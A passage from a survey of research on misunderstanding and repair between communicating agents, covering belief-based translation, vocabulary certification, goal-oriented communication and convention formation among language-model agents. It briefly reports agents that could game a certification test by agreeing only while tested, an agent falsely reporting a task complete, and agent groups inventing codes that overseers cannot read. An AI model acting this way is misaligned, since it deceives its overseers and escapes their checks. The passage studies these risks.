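The two-face example shows this trade. "Glasses" fits both faces, "hat" fits only B, and the speaker reasons at order one with λ = 1. Suppose a literal listener asks for clarification whenever a word leaves it undecided, and the speaker answers with its most specific true word. For B, that word is "hat". For A, the speaker can only repeat "glasses", and the listener guesses. The success rates are:

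| Listener | Shared lexicon | Exchanged lexicon |
|---|---|---|
| Literal, never asks | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Pragmatic, never asks | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Literal, asks when undecided | 3/4 | 1/4 |

With a shared lexicon, asking works exactly as well as the pragmatic step. A listener who asks doesn't have to consider what else the speaker could have said, which matters when there are many alternatives. If a message can mention or omit each of ten features, there are 1,023 possible messages. But the listener has to ask in two thirds of the rounds.

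With the exchanged lexicon, where the listener thinks "hat" fits only A, asking does as much harm as pragmatic reasoning. The listener asks about "glasses", which it finds ambiguous, but never about "hat", because it is sure of the wrong meaning.

A question is also not always worth the time. In the shared-lexicon case, asking after "glasses" raises the literal listener's chance of success from 1/2 to 5/8, so it is worthwhile only if the extra exchange reduces the reward by less than an eighth. *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication* (2025) suggests that artificial listeners could learn to weigh the chance of success against the extra rounds needed, but it concentrates on implicit repair, where the sender designs its message to prevent the error. In the example, a speaker who always said "hat" for B would make the question unnecessary for that face.

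### Detecting a misunderstanding

Before agents can repair a misunderstanding, one of them has to notice it. *Computational mechanisms for resolving misunderstandings* (Van de Braak, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two friends discussing yesterday's dinner. The first says it wasn't very tasty, meaning the appetizer. The second agrees that it was very salty, but the first didn't find the appetizer salty at all. The second may have found it salty, or may mean the main course. To find out what went wrong, the first has to infer how the second understood the original remark, and can't point at either dish to clarify.

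Asking the listener to confirm a message may not reveal a misunderstanding. Suppose the warehouse robots use opposite codes without noise. A flashes blue for "clear". B understands "blocked" and confirms this by flashing its own signal for "blocked", which is also blue. A concludes that B has understood, and would discover the problem only by seeing B set off on the detour. Confirmation fails in the same way with any one-to-one code if B sends and reads with the same lexicon, because B translates the signal into a meaning and then translates that meaning back into the original signal.

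*Computational challenges in explaining communication* describes a similar failure in simulations. Some agents could check their understanding by pointing at a possible target, while others had to infer the meaning of further signals. Both kinds became convinced equally quickly that they understood each other, but the agents that could not point understood each other only at chance level. People regularly clear up misunderstandings about absent things, so these models are missing something that people have.

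A reply in different words is a better check than an echo because it tests another part of the lexicon. In one tactic from *The treachery of words*, the listener uses a new signal to refer to the object it inferred, and the speaker judges from that signal whether the listener understood. This resolved misunderstandings between agents whose lexicons differed greatly. A second tactic, asking for a more informative signal, was most useful when the listener's words were ambiguous. Neither tactic could fix misunderstandings from earlier in the conversation, and exchanges stalled once the speaker had used all its informative signals. A successful misunderstanding gives no sign of error, so it would not trigger repair.

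### Translation by induced belief

An observer who can see both what agents perceive and what they send can build a dictionary for them. Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, do this for neural networks that send each other lists of numbers. They treat two messages as equivalent if both lead a listener to the same belief about the sender's situation. If x_a is what the sender observes and x_b is what the listener observes, message z produces the belief

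β(z, x_b) = P(x_a | z, x_b) ∝ P(z | x_a) P(x_a, x_b).

This is the same Bayesian step by which a pragmatic listener inverts a speaker. The mismatch between z and a possible translation z′ is

q(z, z′) = E[Σ_{x_a} P(x_a | z, x_b) log (P(x_a | z, x_b) / P(x_a | z′, x_b))],

averaged over situations in which both messages are likely. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the beliefs are identical. The translation of z is the message z′ with the smallest mismatch.

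For the robots with noisy lexicons, A's blue and B's yellow both produce a belief of 0.9 in "clear", so their mismatch is 0. The mismatch between A's blue and B's blue is 0.8 log 9 ≈ 1.76. The dictionary therefore translates blue as yellow, which raises the pair's success rate from 0.18 to 0.82.

Matching beliefs can find a phrase that carries the right information even if people rarely use it. A simpler method would choose the phrase people use most often in the situations where the network sends z. If drivers say "ok" in nearly every situation, this simpler method will keep choosing "ok", which conveys almost nothing.

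Andreas and colleagues prove that if rewards run from 0 to 1 and the listener acts optimally on its belief, a translation with a mismatch of at most D lowers the pair's expected reward by at most √(2D). A mismatch of 0.02 therefore lowers it by at most 0.2. For a mismatch of 0.5 or more, the bound is uninformative because it is at least 1, the full range of rewards.

The translation that best preserves belief can differ from the one that leads to the right action. In a version of an example from Andreas and colleagues, the shapes are a large triangle, a small pentagon and a large hexagon, and the listener has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small". The speaker has a name for each shape, but the listener's language has only "few" for the triangle and "many" for the other two. Translating "hexagon" as "many" best preserves belief, but leaves the listener to guess between the levers. Translating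 it as "few" would make the listener pull the right lever while falsely believing that the shape was a triangle. If the shapes are equally common, the success rate is 2/3 with "many" and 5/6 with "few". Andreas and colleagues choose to preserve belief because they want people to understand the networks as well as work with them.

They tested the method on colours, bird photographs and a driving game in which two cars that cannot see each other have to avoid colliding. For the driving game, they collected nearly 400 games between people, with more than 2,000 messages. The table shows how often a listener could tell which of two situations a driving message came from:

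| Sender and listener | Random translation | Most frequent phrase | Matching belief | Listener's own language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person to network | 50% | 45% | 61% | 85% |
| Network to simulated person | 50% | 45% | 57% | 77% |

Belief matching recovered some of the information, but much less than a shared language would convey. It had even less effect on driving. Networks completed 67% of drives with translated human messages, compared with 64% when the translations were random. The human player in these drives was a replay of a recorded game, so only the network could react. The method did better on the two picture tasks, where it beat both alternatives. In one task, the simulated person identified colours slightly more accurately from the network's translated messages than from human descriptions.

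The dictionary requires many examples of both languages in comparable situations, and it treats each phrase as a unit. It also bases a message's meaning to a listener on how senders use that message, so it would mistranslate for an agent that gives a signal one meaning when sending it and another when receiving it.

### Certifying a vocabulary

Instead of translating, agents can find out which words they already use in the same way and rely on those. Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication*, propose a procedure for this. One agent might tell another to flag "high-risk" cases and mean any cause for concern, while the other flags only severe ones. Both would believe that they were following the same policy. Schoenegger and colleagues define a term's stimulus meaning as the pattern of an agent's verdicts on observable events, and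 certify each term as follows:

1. Show both agents the same events and ask whether the term applies. Each answers yes, no or neutral.
2. Record the verdicts in a public ledger, so that outsiders can check the result.
3. Count the k events on which both answered yes or no, and the c events among them on which they contradicted each other.
4. Calculate an upper limit u on the true rate of contradiction.
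5. Certify the term if u is no higher than a threshold τ and the agents both took a side often enough.

The limit allows for the small sample. With p̂ = c/k, it is

u = [p̂ + z²/(2k) + z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/k + z²/(4k²))] / (1 + z²/k),

where z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. If the agents never contradict each other, this simplifies to z²/(k + z²), so a threshold of 5% requires at least 52 events. A single contradiction raises the requirement to 87. Schoenegger and colleagues present the result as a guarantee, but the formula is an approximation. A term with a true contradiction rate just above 5% would get through 52 events without a contradiction about 6.9% of the time, more often than the promised 5%. An exact calculation would require 59 events.

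The agents then use only certified terms for decisions on which they need to agree. They retest these terms regularly on new events and drop any that fail. To restore a dropped term, the agent with fewer yes-or-no verdicts on it adopts the other's usage, and both take the test again. With this rule, the two robots can decide which of them should translate, though Schoenegger and colleagues describe this step as only a sketch.

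They first simulated two agents with six colour words. Each run had 400 events for testing and 600 for measuring the results, with a threshold of 5%. Random noise turned 5% of verdicts neutral and reversed 1% of the rest.

| Agents' meanings | Disagreement, all terms | Disagreement, certified terms | Average terms certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.8 |
| Different for some terms | 7.4% | 2.1% | 2.6 |
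| Random | 40.7% | 1.8% | 0.2 |

Identical agents contradict each other whenever noise reverses exactly one of their verdicts, which happens about 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 2% of the time. Certification therefore removed nearly all the disagreement that did not come from noise. It also rejected more than a third of the terms that the agents used identically. When meanings were random, 95 of 100 runs correctly certified no terms, so the 96% drop in disagreement in the last row came mostly from the agents having no terms left to use.

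In a longer simulation, Schoenegger and colleagues changed one agent's use of a term after ten rounds of testing. Without retesting, disagreement on certified terms rose from 2.2% to 4.6%. Retesting brought disagreement back to about 2% but cut the certified vocabulary from 4.4 terms to 3.5. Restoring terms by agreement raised the vocabulary to 4.0 terms.

Their next study showed that a higher threshold always certifies more terms but allows more disagreement. They suggest thresholds of 2–5% where safety is critical and 10–20% for exploratory work.

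In the last experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues used two versions of a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, as content moderators. They trained each version on 150 examples with different patterns of labels, so that their policies differed. They tested six terms on 120 posts with a threshold of 6%, and only "benign" and "sensitive" were certified. On 50 new posts, disagreement was 5.3% for all six terms and 2.6% for the two certified ones. Two terms and 50 posts allow at most 100 comparisons, so 2.6% is only one or two contradictions. The experiment shows that the procedure can run on language models but gives only a rough idea of the benefit.

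### From tested events to untested ones

Agreement on tested events supports a statistical claim about new events from the same source, but it does not guarantee agreement on every other event. Suppose the robots disagree about "blocked" in every aisle with a cable on the floor and agree in all others. If cables lie in 1% of aisles, "blocked" can rightly pass a test that allows 5% disagreement. In another warehouse where half the aisles have cables, the robots will disagree half the time.

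The term "stimulus meaning" comes from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who described this problem in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist who hears "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past cannot tell from those occasions alone whether the word means a rabbit or some part of one. Such a difference between agents is harmless until an event fits one meaning but not the other, so the designers have to include events that are likely to reveal the difference.

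Certification can also miss disagreements because it counts only contradictions. In the simulations, both agents had to take a side on at least 10% of the events on which either of them did. A term could therefore pass even if one agent was neutral on nine out of ten events that the other judged. If the term is "escalate", one agent could raise the alarm while the other does nothing.

The guarantee also covers only one term at a time. If a decision depends on four terms and agents disagree about each in 2% of cases, they could disagree about the decision in up to 8% of cases. Schoenegger and colleagues point out that agents might agree on "high" and on "risk" but not on "high-risk", and that "sensitive" can mean different things in medicine and politics. They also assume that agents give honest verdicts. An agent that recognised the test could agree during it and use the term differently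 afterwards, so the researchers suggest testing at random times and using events withheld from the agents.

### Reaching a goal with no common language

Two agents might not even share a way to ask for a verdict. Juba and Sudan (2007), in *Towards Universal Semantic Communication*, imagine Bob, on Earth, receiving radio messages from an alien called Alice. A more practical case is a computer that has no driver for the printer connected to it.

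If Alice meant "left" by "right" and reversed all related words in the same way, she and Bob could have a conversation that made sense to both. Since Bob could not detect the reversal, Juba and Sudan don't require him to recover Alice's intended meanings. They judge success by whether Bob achieves a goal, in this case answering yes-or-no questions that are too hard for him alone.

Bob's universal strategy is to search through interpreters, which are programs that turn his questions into messages for Alice and her replies into answers:

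1. Bob lists all possible programs, starting with the shortest.
2. He runs each for a short time and gradually raises the limits, so that a slow or endless program cannot hold up the others.
3. Through each program, he questions Alice about a proposed answer in a way that would expose a false one.
4. If the answer survives repeated checks, he accepts it. Otherwise he moves on.

A wrong interpreter wastes time but almost never leads Bob to a wrong answer, because a false claim is very unlikely to pass the checks. If Alice can help, some interpreter works, and Bob eventually reaches it. Alice counts as able to help if some efficient partner could get the answers from her whatever messages came before. This excludes an Alice who secretly reverses her answers at random from one message to the next.

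Juba and Sudan prove that this strategy works for every problem in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the question. Outside PSPACE, no strategy works with every helpful Alice if the possible Alices include all those who use an easily computed recoding of another's language. The same limit applies when Bob understands Alice perfectly but does not trust her, and in both cases he can use only answers that he can check.

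The drawback is the cost. For one version of the strategy, the running time is at most on the order of

2^(4b) n^(4r) p(n),

where b is the length in bits of the shortest interpreter that works, n is the length of the question, n^r is that interpreter's running time and p is a polynomial. Each extra bit multiplies this bound by 16.

Some exponential growth in search time is unavoidable. Suppose Alice ignores every message that does not begin with a secret password. Alice doesn't respond until Bob finds it, so he has to try about a million passwords if it is 20 bits long and a trillion if it is 40. Bob could avoid this search only if all PSPACE problems were easy enough for him to solve without Alice. Juba and Sudan suggest that the search could be faster if Bob had to deal with only a restricted set of languages.

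In another case, Alice can solve only some problems. Bob then looks for pairs of translators, one for his questions and one for Alice's replies, and keeps the pairs that regularly produce solutions he can verify. The computation required again grows exponentially with the translators' length.

In *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication*, Goldreich, Juba and Sudan (2009) extend the theory to goals in general. They call the feedback an agent needs "sensing", the ability to check whether it is making progress towards its goal. In *Compatibility among Diversity*, Juba concludes that a device needs a form of sensing to work with a diverse population of other devices. Robot B has sensing if it can see whether the aisle was really blocked. If it takes the detour without checking the aisle, it cannot tell whether the detour was necessary.

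More detailed feedback makes the search much shorter. With ten signals for ten meanings, an agent that learns only whether its whole code is right may have to try nearly all of the 3.6 million possible codes. If the agent instead learns after each signal whether it read that signal correctly, it makes at most 9 + 8 + … + 1 = 45 mistakes.

### Repairing concepts between people and AI systems

People who use generative AI often give feedback on the whole result when the problem lies in one part of it. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2025) describes someone who asks an AI system to redesign a poster to appeal more to a five-year-old. The requester has bold shapes and little text in mind, but the system produces bright colours and cartoons. Complaining that the poster is "too childish" doesn't specify whether to change the colours, the lettering, the pictures or the amount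 of text. With three options for each of these, there are 81 possible posters. Rejecting whole posters could take 80 attempts, whereas feedback on each feature would need to rule out at most eight wrong options.

Subramonyam and colleagues call each party's interpretation a "conceptual frame". It contains the features that seem relevant, their preferred values, the relations and constraints between them, the goals and priorities, and the broader idea that organises them. Two frames can differ in any of these components. For example, the requester and the system might both consider text density and novelty but rank them differently.

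An alignment game is a series of exchanges that finds and repairs such differences. The requester can intervene at three points:

- **The situation.** Mentioning that children will see the poster from across a school hallway gives the system new information, from which it can infer that the text should be larger.
- **The reasoning.** Comparing the poster to a children's museum instead of a birthday party can change several features at once, if the system understands the comparison.
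- **The frame itself.** The requester can ask for less text or put readability above novelty.

The response shows whether the change worked or further repair is needed. The game ends when the remaining differences between the two frames no longer matter for the task. Like Juba and Sudan, Subramonyam and colleagues define success by the goal, but here the sensing comes from the person's judgement, which may change as the work develops.

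Subramonyam and colleagues suggest that interfaces could show parts of the system's frame, so that users don't have to guess what it misunderstood. They caution that such a display may not reflect what the model is computing. One test would be to change an entry and check whether the output changes accordingly. The framework draws on cognitive science, existing interfaces and more than 200 hours of discussion, and the paper applies it to examples from education, coding and writing. These examples show how the moves fit together, but measuring how much effort the moves save would take trials with users.

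Such a system should probably start some repairs itself. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy* cites experiments in which people started repairs less often when they communicated through a text interface, and even less often when they knew an artificial agent had produced the words.

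## Language-model agents and their partners

Agents built on large language models start with far more common ground than the warehouse robots. They have learned from much of the same text, and they usually write to each other in English. But two of them could define "blocked" the same way and still disagree about whether an aisle with a cable on the floor is blocked.

How a language model interprets a phrase depends on its weights θ, the numbers that training has set, and on its context c, which includes its instructions and the conversation so far. If o is something that the phrase w might refer to, the model's reading is a distribution

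P(o | w, c; θ).

Two agents can therefore differ in θ or in c. Models from different developers have different weights and may apply "high-risk" to different cases. Two copies of one model have the same weights, but if a user has told one copy that "the usual place" means the loading dock, the other copy doesn't have that information. A person talking to a model sees the same conversation as the model but may interpret words and pictures differently.

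### The argument about loss in natural language

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, put the blame on language itself. A model computes with long lists of numbers and has to turn its internal state h into a message f(h). Many states can produce the same sentence, so the receiver can only form an estimate, ĥ. Zhou and colleagues average the squared errors over the agents j and add them up over T rounds:

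L = Σ_{t=1}^{T} E_j ‖h_t^(j) − ĥ_t^(j)‖².

They argue that L can never reach zero with ordinary language, so agents that rely on it gradually diverge. They propose building models that exchange structured numerical messages instead.

However, information loss and misalignment can each occur without the other. Suppose robot A's internal state records whether the aisle is clear and whether A's battery is low. A flashes blue for "clear" and yellow for "blocked", and B reads both correctly. The light conveys nothing about the battery, yet B always takes the right route. Now suppose the state records only the aisle, and B reads the colors the opposite way. No information is lost, because anyone who knows A's code can recover the state from the light, but B takes the wrong route every time. For the receiver to act correctly, the message has to distinguish the states that call for different actions,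 and the receiver has to read it with the sender's code.

Whether the agents must lose some information also depends on how much they may write. A state of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each holds at most 65,536 bits. A token (a word or part of a word) from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry about 16.6 bits, so about 4,000 tokens could in principle spell out the whole state. That would be very inefficient, but it shows that the limit comes from the message's length, not from the use of words. Sending numbers instead of words would not guarantee agreement either, because two separately trained models could have incompatible codes, like the rotated ones that contrastive training allows.

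The total L grows with T because none of its terms can be negative, so its growth does not show that misreadings compound. They do compound when agents pass on reports without checking them. If each of ten agents in a chain relays a report correctly 95% of the time, the report reaches the end intact only about 60% of the time. An agent that inspects the aisle itself can stop the error from spreading. Zhou and colleagues' practical examples fit this pattern better than their formula does. One agent may interpret an open-ended goal such as "optimize efficiency" differently from another, or report a task as complete when it has done nothing, and the next agent then plans around the false report.

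The paper is theoretical, but experiments with referential games partly test its claims. If English were the main obstacle, every pair that communicates in English should struggle.

### People, models and mixed pairs

*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of people, pairs of copies of GPT-5 (a 2025 OpenAI model since surpassed by newer ones) and mixed pairs. Each pair saw a grid of ten tangrams, ambiguous figures made of simple geometric shapes. In each round, one player described a figure and the other tried to pick it from the grid. Both were then shown the target and the listener's choice, and they swapped roles. A game had five blocks of ten rounds, and each figure was the target once per block. The retained data came from 109 people, who did not know whether their partner was a person or a program.

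To see whether pairs settled on fixed descriptions, Jones and colleagues measured the overlap between a figure's description in one block and the next. They divided the number of words the two descriptions shared by the total number of distinct words across them. "Leaping dancer with raised arm" and "leaping dancer" share two of five distinct words, so their overlap is 0.4.

| Pair | Accuracy, first block | Accuracy, last block | Words per description, last block | Word overlap, last block | Descriptions using only analogies |
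|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 | 0.43 | 68% |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 56 | about 0.86 | 5% |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | 70% | 30 | 0.30 | 24% |

All three kinds of pair used English, and chance accuracy was 10% for each. GPT-5 communicated almost perfectly with its own copy, so information lost by using natural language cannot explain why it did so badly with people. This is a modest test of how much natural language can convey, because identifying one of ten figures requires only about 3.3 bits. Conveying a long plan with many dependencies would require much more.

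People mostly described the figures with analogies such as "the ice skater", while GPT-5 mostly described triangles and their positions. When a person played with GPT-5, the person often proposed a short name that GPT-5 did not adopt. People also wrote longer messages to GPT-5 than to other people. When two people or two copies of GPT-5 played together, the speaker reused more of a description if it had worked the last time. GPT-5 showed no significant sign of doing so when its listener was a person.

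These differences might have been only stylistic, so Jones and colleagues ran a second experiment with a new prompt, instructing GPT-5 to use analogies, keep descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. They compared 39 mixed games with this prompt, 39 with the old one and 32 games between people. With the new prompt, GPT-5's descriptions were about as short as people's, just over half used only analogies, and it reused more words after a success. People judged it to be human 59% of the time, up from 12%. Accuracy also improved, but both accuracy and word overlap remained well below the levels in games between two people.

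Jones and colleagues conclude that partners need compatible interpretations of the figures before they can build conventions on them. A person and a model may both say "dancer" but see the dancer in different figures. The second experiment supports this view by ruling out message length as the main cause, though it did not directly measure what each partner saw. Two copies of GPT-5 did well with the new prompt, but the researchers had revised that prompt using games between copies, so the success partly reflects how they chose the prompt.

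The original GPT-5 pairs could have reached their near-perfect score without either copy considering what the other understood. After each round, both learned which figure the description referred to. If the speaker later repeats most of that description's 56 words, the listener can find the earlier round in its context and pick the same figure. This strategy fails when a human partner changes "ice skater" to "dancer".

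Results also vary between tasks. Jones and colleagues contrast their results with those of Zeng and colleagues, who used pictures of baskets and kept one player as the speaker throughout, and found that pairs of models got less accurate over time. But in games with invented vocabularies instead of English, people and language models have learned to communicate reliably with each other.

### Success without a shared history

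Two agents that use the same words may have agreed on them or may simply have the same habits. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, separated these explanations by creating artificial pairs from players who had never met. They matched rounds from different real pairs that had the same target and came at a similar stage of the game. For example, a player from a pair that calls a piece "the dinosaur" might be matched with one from a pair that calls it "the dragon". Both players have practice with the piece but not with each other, so any overlap that depends on a shared history should disappear.

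They applied this test to 42 recorded pairs of people and 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents. In each game, the players saw 20 coloured tangram pieces, and one had to guide the other to the target. A correct choice earned a point and a wrong one lost two, and the players swapped roles after each success. GPT-5 used high reasoning effort, whereas Jones and colleagues had set it to low.

| | People | GPT-5 |
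|---|---|---|
| Rounds solved | 99.8% | 95.0% |
| Messages needed per success, first 20 rounds | 3.93 | 2.03 |
| Messages needed per success, whole session | 2.56 | 2.03 |
| Average length of a message, in tokens | about 7 | about 59 |

People needed fewer messages as a session went on, and near the end they used about 30% as many content words per round as at the start. GPT-5 still used about 90% as many. It also failed more often in later rounds, despite the longer shared history.

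About one in five human messages contained an expression that both partners used. The odds of such a message were nearly seven times as high in real human pairs as in artificial ones. With GPT-5, the average share of such messages was 97.9% in real pairs and 98.2% in artificial ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that the agents succeeded without conceptual pacts, which are temporary agreements between two particular partners about what to call something.

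Agents with such long messages can hardly show anything else on this measure. If every token had an independent 5% chance of belonging to a shared expression, a seven-token message would contain at least one 30% of the time and a 59-token message 95% of the time. The number of expressions the partners shared has more room to vary. Real GPT-5 pairs produced 3.4 distinct shared expressions per round and artificial pairs 2.2, which suggests that shared history had some effect, although the artificial pairs also had slightly fewer messages per round. Wang and colleagues likewise describe the effect as marginal rather than absent.

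The agents also had less opportunity to form pacts. A game ended as soon as a speaker revealed the target's label, so each piece came up an average of 1.7 times in the agents' games, compared with 3.9 times in people's. But people had shortened their descriptions by the second mention, and GPT-5 had barely done so. The instructions didn't reward either group for brevity, but people find talking tiring, and a model has no similar reason to write less.

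The two GPT-5 studies are compatible. Jones and colleagues' agents started at 56% accuracy and needed feedback from earlier rounds to improve. Wang and colleagues' agents solved about 96% of their first 20 rounds, perhaps because they reasoned longer and could mention colours, so they had little left to learn from each other. To test whether the improvement in the first study depended on the partner, one could replace one agent before the last block with a copy of GPT-5 that had played a different game. Accuracy would stay at 99% if the descriptions worked for any copy of GPT-5, and fall if they relied on conventions the original pair had developed.

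### Training models to form conventions

Two studies from 2025 trained models to shorten their descriptions, one by rewarding descriptions that worked with a listener and the other by having models imitate people.

Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, simulated games between a speaker and a listener, both based on Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter model from Google. The players saw four images, and each image was the target five times. For each target, the speaker produced four descriptions and the listener responded to each one. The training method then preferred

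t* = the shortest description that led to the right image

over every description that was longer or led to the wrong one. Suppose the four descriptions of a photograph are:

- "a child in a red coat flying a kite on a beach" (right)
- "a beach with a child and a kite" (right)
- "child in red coat" (right)
- "kite" (wrong)

The speaker learns to prefer "child in red coat" to the other three. Rewarding only success would rank the first three equally, above "kite", while rewarding only brevity would favour "kite".

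Each comparison is between descriptions for the same round, so none rewards the speaker for using fewer words than it did last time. At the first mention, "red coat" might fail because two children wear red, but it may be enough once the listener has seen which child the speaker meant. Both models have the earlier rounds in their context, so the best length falls as the game goes on, and the speaker learns to shorten its descriptions to match.

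The researchers then tested the speaker with people, on images it had not seen in training. Over a game, descriptions of photographs became 41% shorter while success rose by about 15%. Descriptions of tangrams became 29% shorter while success rose by 27%. People also responded faster by the end, and faster than they did to a speaker trained on success alone. That speaker was more accurate, but its messages were much longer and did not get shorter. When Vaduguru and colleagues paired an artificial listener with a speaker trained only for brevity, the listener's accuracy fell almost to chance.

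A listener could have learned that a certain phrase went with image C and kept answering "C" without looking at the image. To prevent this copying, the researchers showed the training listener the images again in a new order before each guess.

In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) trained models without a listener. They searched 2,000 television scripts for places where a character mentions something and later refers to it more briefly. From these they made about 21,000 pairs of continuations. Roughly half trained the models to prefer the shorter phrase for a repeated mention. The rest trained them to keep the full phrase for the first mention, when the listener would not yet know what the short one meant. The models also learned to write a special marker before any repeated mention.

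The test was a word game in which the speaker had to describe one of four related household objects to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, without using the object's name. Each object came up six times. Before the extra training, the models often wrote longer descriptions as the game went on. Afterwards, Google's Gemma 2 cut its descriptions from 42.1 to 31.0 characters and Meta's Llama 3.1 from 48.4 to 41.6, while accuracy rose. Human speakers who settled on consistent wording got down to 17.3 characters. That figure excludes the 35.5% of human speakers who kept changing their wording, many of them apparently because they thought the rules required it.

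The training also affected a very different task, answering questions about official documents. In 481 test cases, the trained Gemma used a shorter phrase than the original model 121 times and a longer one 45 times, and most of the rest were ties. The models had therefore learned to shorten repeated mentions in general, not only in one game.

### Copying words or modelling a reader

Repeated, shorter descriptions look like evidence that a speaker is thinking about its listener, but simpler rules can produce them too. The rules differ in what happens when the listener makes a mistake or someone new takes over:

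| Speaker's rule | After a success | After a failure | With a new listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the last wording | same words | same words | same words |
| Shorten every repeated mention | fewer words | fewer words | fewer words |
| Keep whatever worked | same words | different words | same words |
| Model how the listener reads | fewer words, if they will still work | words that address the mistake | a full description again |

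GPT-5's behaviour with human listeners in the first experiment looks most like the first rule, since its reuse of words hardly depended on whether those words had worked. With copies of itself, and with people after the prompt change, its behaviour fits the third rule, but a speaker that modelled its listener would also repeat successful words. Wang and colleagues found little partner-specific behaviour, so their results can be explained without assuming that the speaker models its partner.

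Training on television scripts teaches the model the second rule. No listener responded during training, so the model could not learn which abbreviations would confuse one. Hua and colleagues say that their models do not account for the trade-offs that lead people to shorten their speech. They suggest that future systems should also learn to return to fuller descriptions when a listener seems confused.

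Vaduguru and colleagues' speaker comes closer to the fourth rule, because a listener's choices determined which descriptions it learned to prefer. It has probably learned a good deal about what a typical listener understands at each stage of a game. But it has no separate listener model to consult or correct, whereas the speaker that Zhu and colleagues trained on listeners with different vocabularies does. The gains with people show that its descriptions suit human listeners, but they don't show that it infers how each listener is interpreting its words.

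In all these experiments, the pairs stayed together for the whole game. Hawkins and colleagues found that people lengthen their descriptions when they change partners. A similar test for models would replace the listener halfway through and tell the speaker that the newcomer had not seen the earlier rounds. A speaker that only followed the conversation would keep saying "red coat", whereas one that modelled the newcomer would explain which child it meant. Designers can also give an agent an explicit model of its partner, as Adaptive Theory of Mind does by simulating partners at several orders of reasoning.

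### GlossoGen

More recent models can go beyond shortening their English and invent codes. *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform for studying how this happens. In its main task, a cube-shaped alien called a Veyru falls ill on Earth. According to Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026), one agent is a stranger who can see the patient but knows no Veyru medicine, and the other is a doctor who knows the medicine but cannot see the patient. The stranger must report the symptoms, which include sounds and colours, and the doctor must send back instructions. The Veyru gets worse while they talk, so longer messages put it at greater risk.

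Over repeated rounds, the agents moved away from English. A news report, *AI agents can develop languages humans can't understand* (2026), gives the example of an instruction that began as a full sentence and ended up as "@D8fB". The other agent understood it and acted on it. Nobody had told the agents to use a code. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues identify three conditions that such codes needed:

- **Pressure to be efficient.** The agents had to gain something by communicating more briefly.
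- **A strong model.** Weaker models did not invent new languages.
- **A discussion stage.** Between rounds, in what the researchers call a "postmortem", the agents could review what had happened and agree on conventions.

The discussion stage removes much of the difficulty in Lewis's signalling game, because these agents already share English and can use it to agree on meanings. If the doctor proposes that "D" will stand for a certain treatment and the stranger accepts, neither has to guess how the other will interpret "D". The warehouse robots could have used a similar discussion to settle which of them should translate. That the agents needed this stage suggests they did not agree on meanings through recursive reasoning during the rounds alone, though the discussion may involve some reasoning about what the other agent will understand.

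The codes were compositional. The parts of a message contributed to its meaning, and agents could form new words from existing parts. Suppose a doctor might apply any of ten treatments to any of ten places. If every combination has its own signal, a newcomer has to learn 100 signals. If each message instead combines a symbol for the treatment with a symbol for the place, the newcomer has to learn only 20 symbols and can understand combinations it has never seen.

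This kind of structure could help explain how new agents picked up a code. They learned it actively and from use alone, without the discussion in which the original agents had agreed on it. Even weaker models that could not have invented the code could learn it. *Searching for Structure* (2024), an earlier study of language models in a referential game, found that artificial languages became easier to learn as each generation of learners passed them to the next.

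Learning from use does not show that a newcomer has a model of its partner's mind. The newcomer can simply notice that a treatment follows whenever "D" appears, much as Adhikari and Gmytrasiewicz's literal listener counts which messages go with which states. An agent could also learn what the group does with "D" without learning why, and then misapply "D" in a situation the group has never discussed.

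Stengel-Eskin and colleagues controlled the pressure, the models and the discussion stage, so they could compare results under different conditions. This gives better evidence about causes than watching agents in an open-ended setting. But the alien task strongly rewards brevity and repeats the same kind of exchange, and the work that many groups of agents do has neither feature.

### Emergence World

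Emergence World is a simulated environment for studying agents in a much less controlled setting. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Emergence World* because they thought short tests with a single score miss how groups of agents change over weeks or months. *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out* (Fernández de Lis, 2026) describes a later experiment with eight worlds, each with ten agents and the same rules. Seven worlds each ran on a single model and the eighth on a mixture. The agents had more than 120 tools and access to real news. The experiment lasted 16 days, though the world running on Grok 4.3 collapsed on the fourth day.

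Several expressions spread widely and took on local meanings:

| World | Expression | Local meaning | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | "clean null" | a confirmed absence of a signal, which itself counts as evidence | 863 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | "name-first" | taking responsibility for a claim by putting one's name to it | 1,065 |
| Mixed models | "cold read" | an independent check to settle a dispute | 1,472 |

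The agents used another phrase, "ledger remembers who", to warn that actions would have consequences. One agent began repeating it, others adopted it, and together they used it nearly 5,000 times, or about 31 times per agent per day. Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, notes that nobody instructed the agents to invent expressions or rewarded them for doing so. The agents also used some of the phrases as patterns for new ones.

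Outsiders, including people, may be unable to follow such codes. The share of messages that the researchers could not understand approached 55% in the Gemini world and 50% in the GPT world, but it stayed below 5% for almost the whole experiment in the Qwen and Mistral worlds.

Each model had only one world, so these differences may not be due to the models. A phrase that happened to spread early could have shaped everything that followed, just as early luck decides which code the urn learners reach. Ten agents in the same world are not ten independent trials, because they copy each other. Several runs with each model would show how much of the gap between Gemini and Qwen was due to chance.

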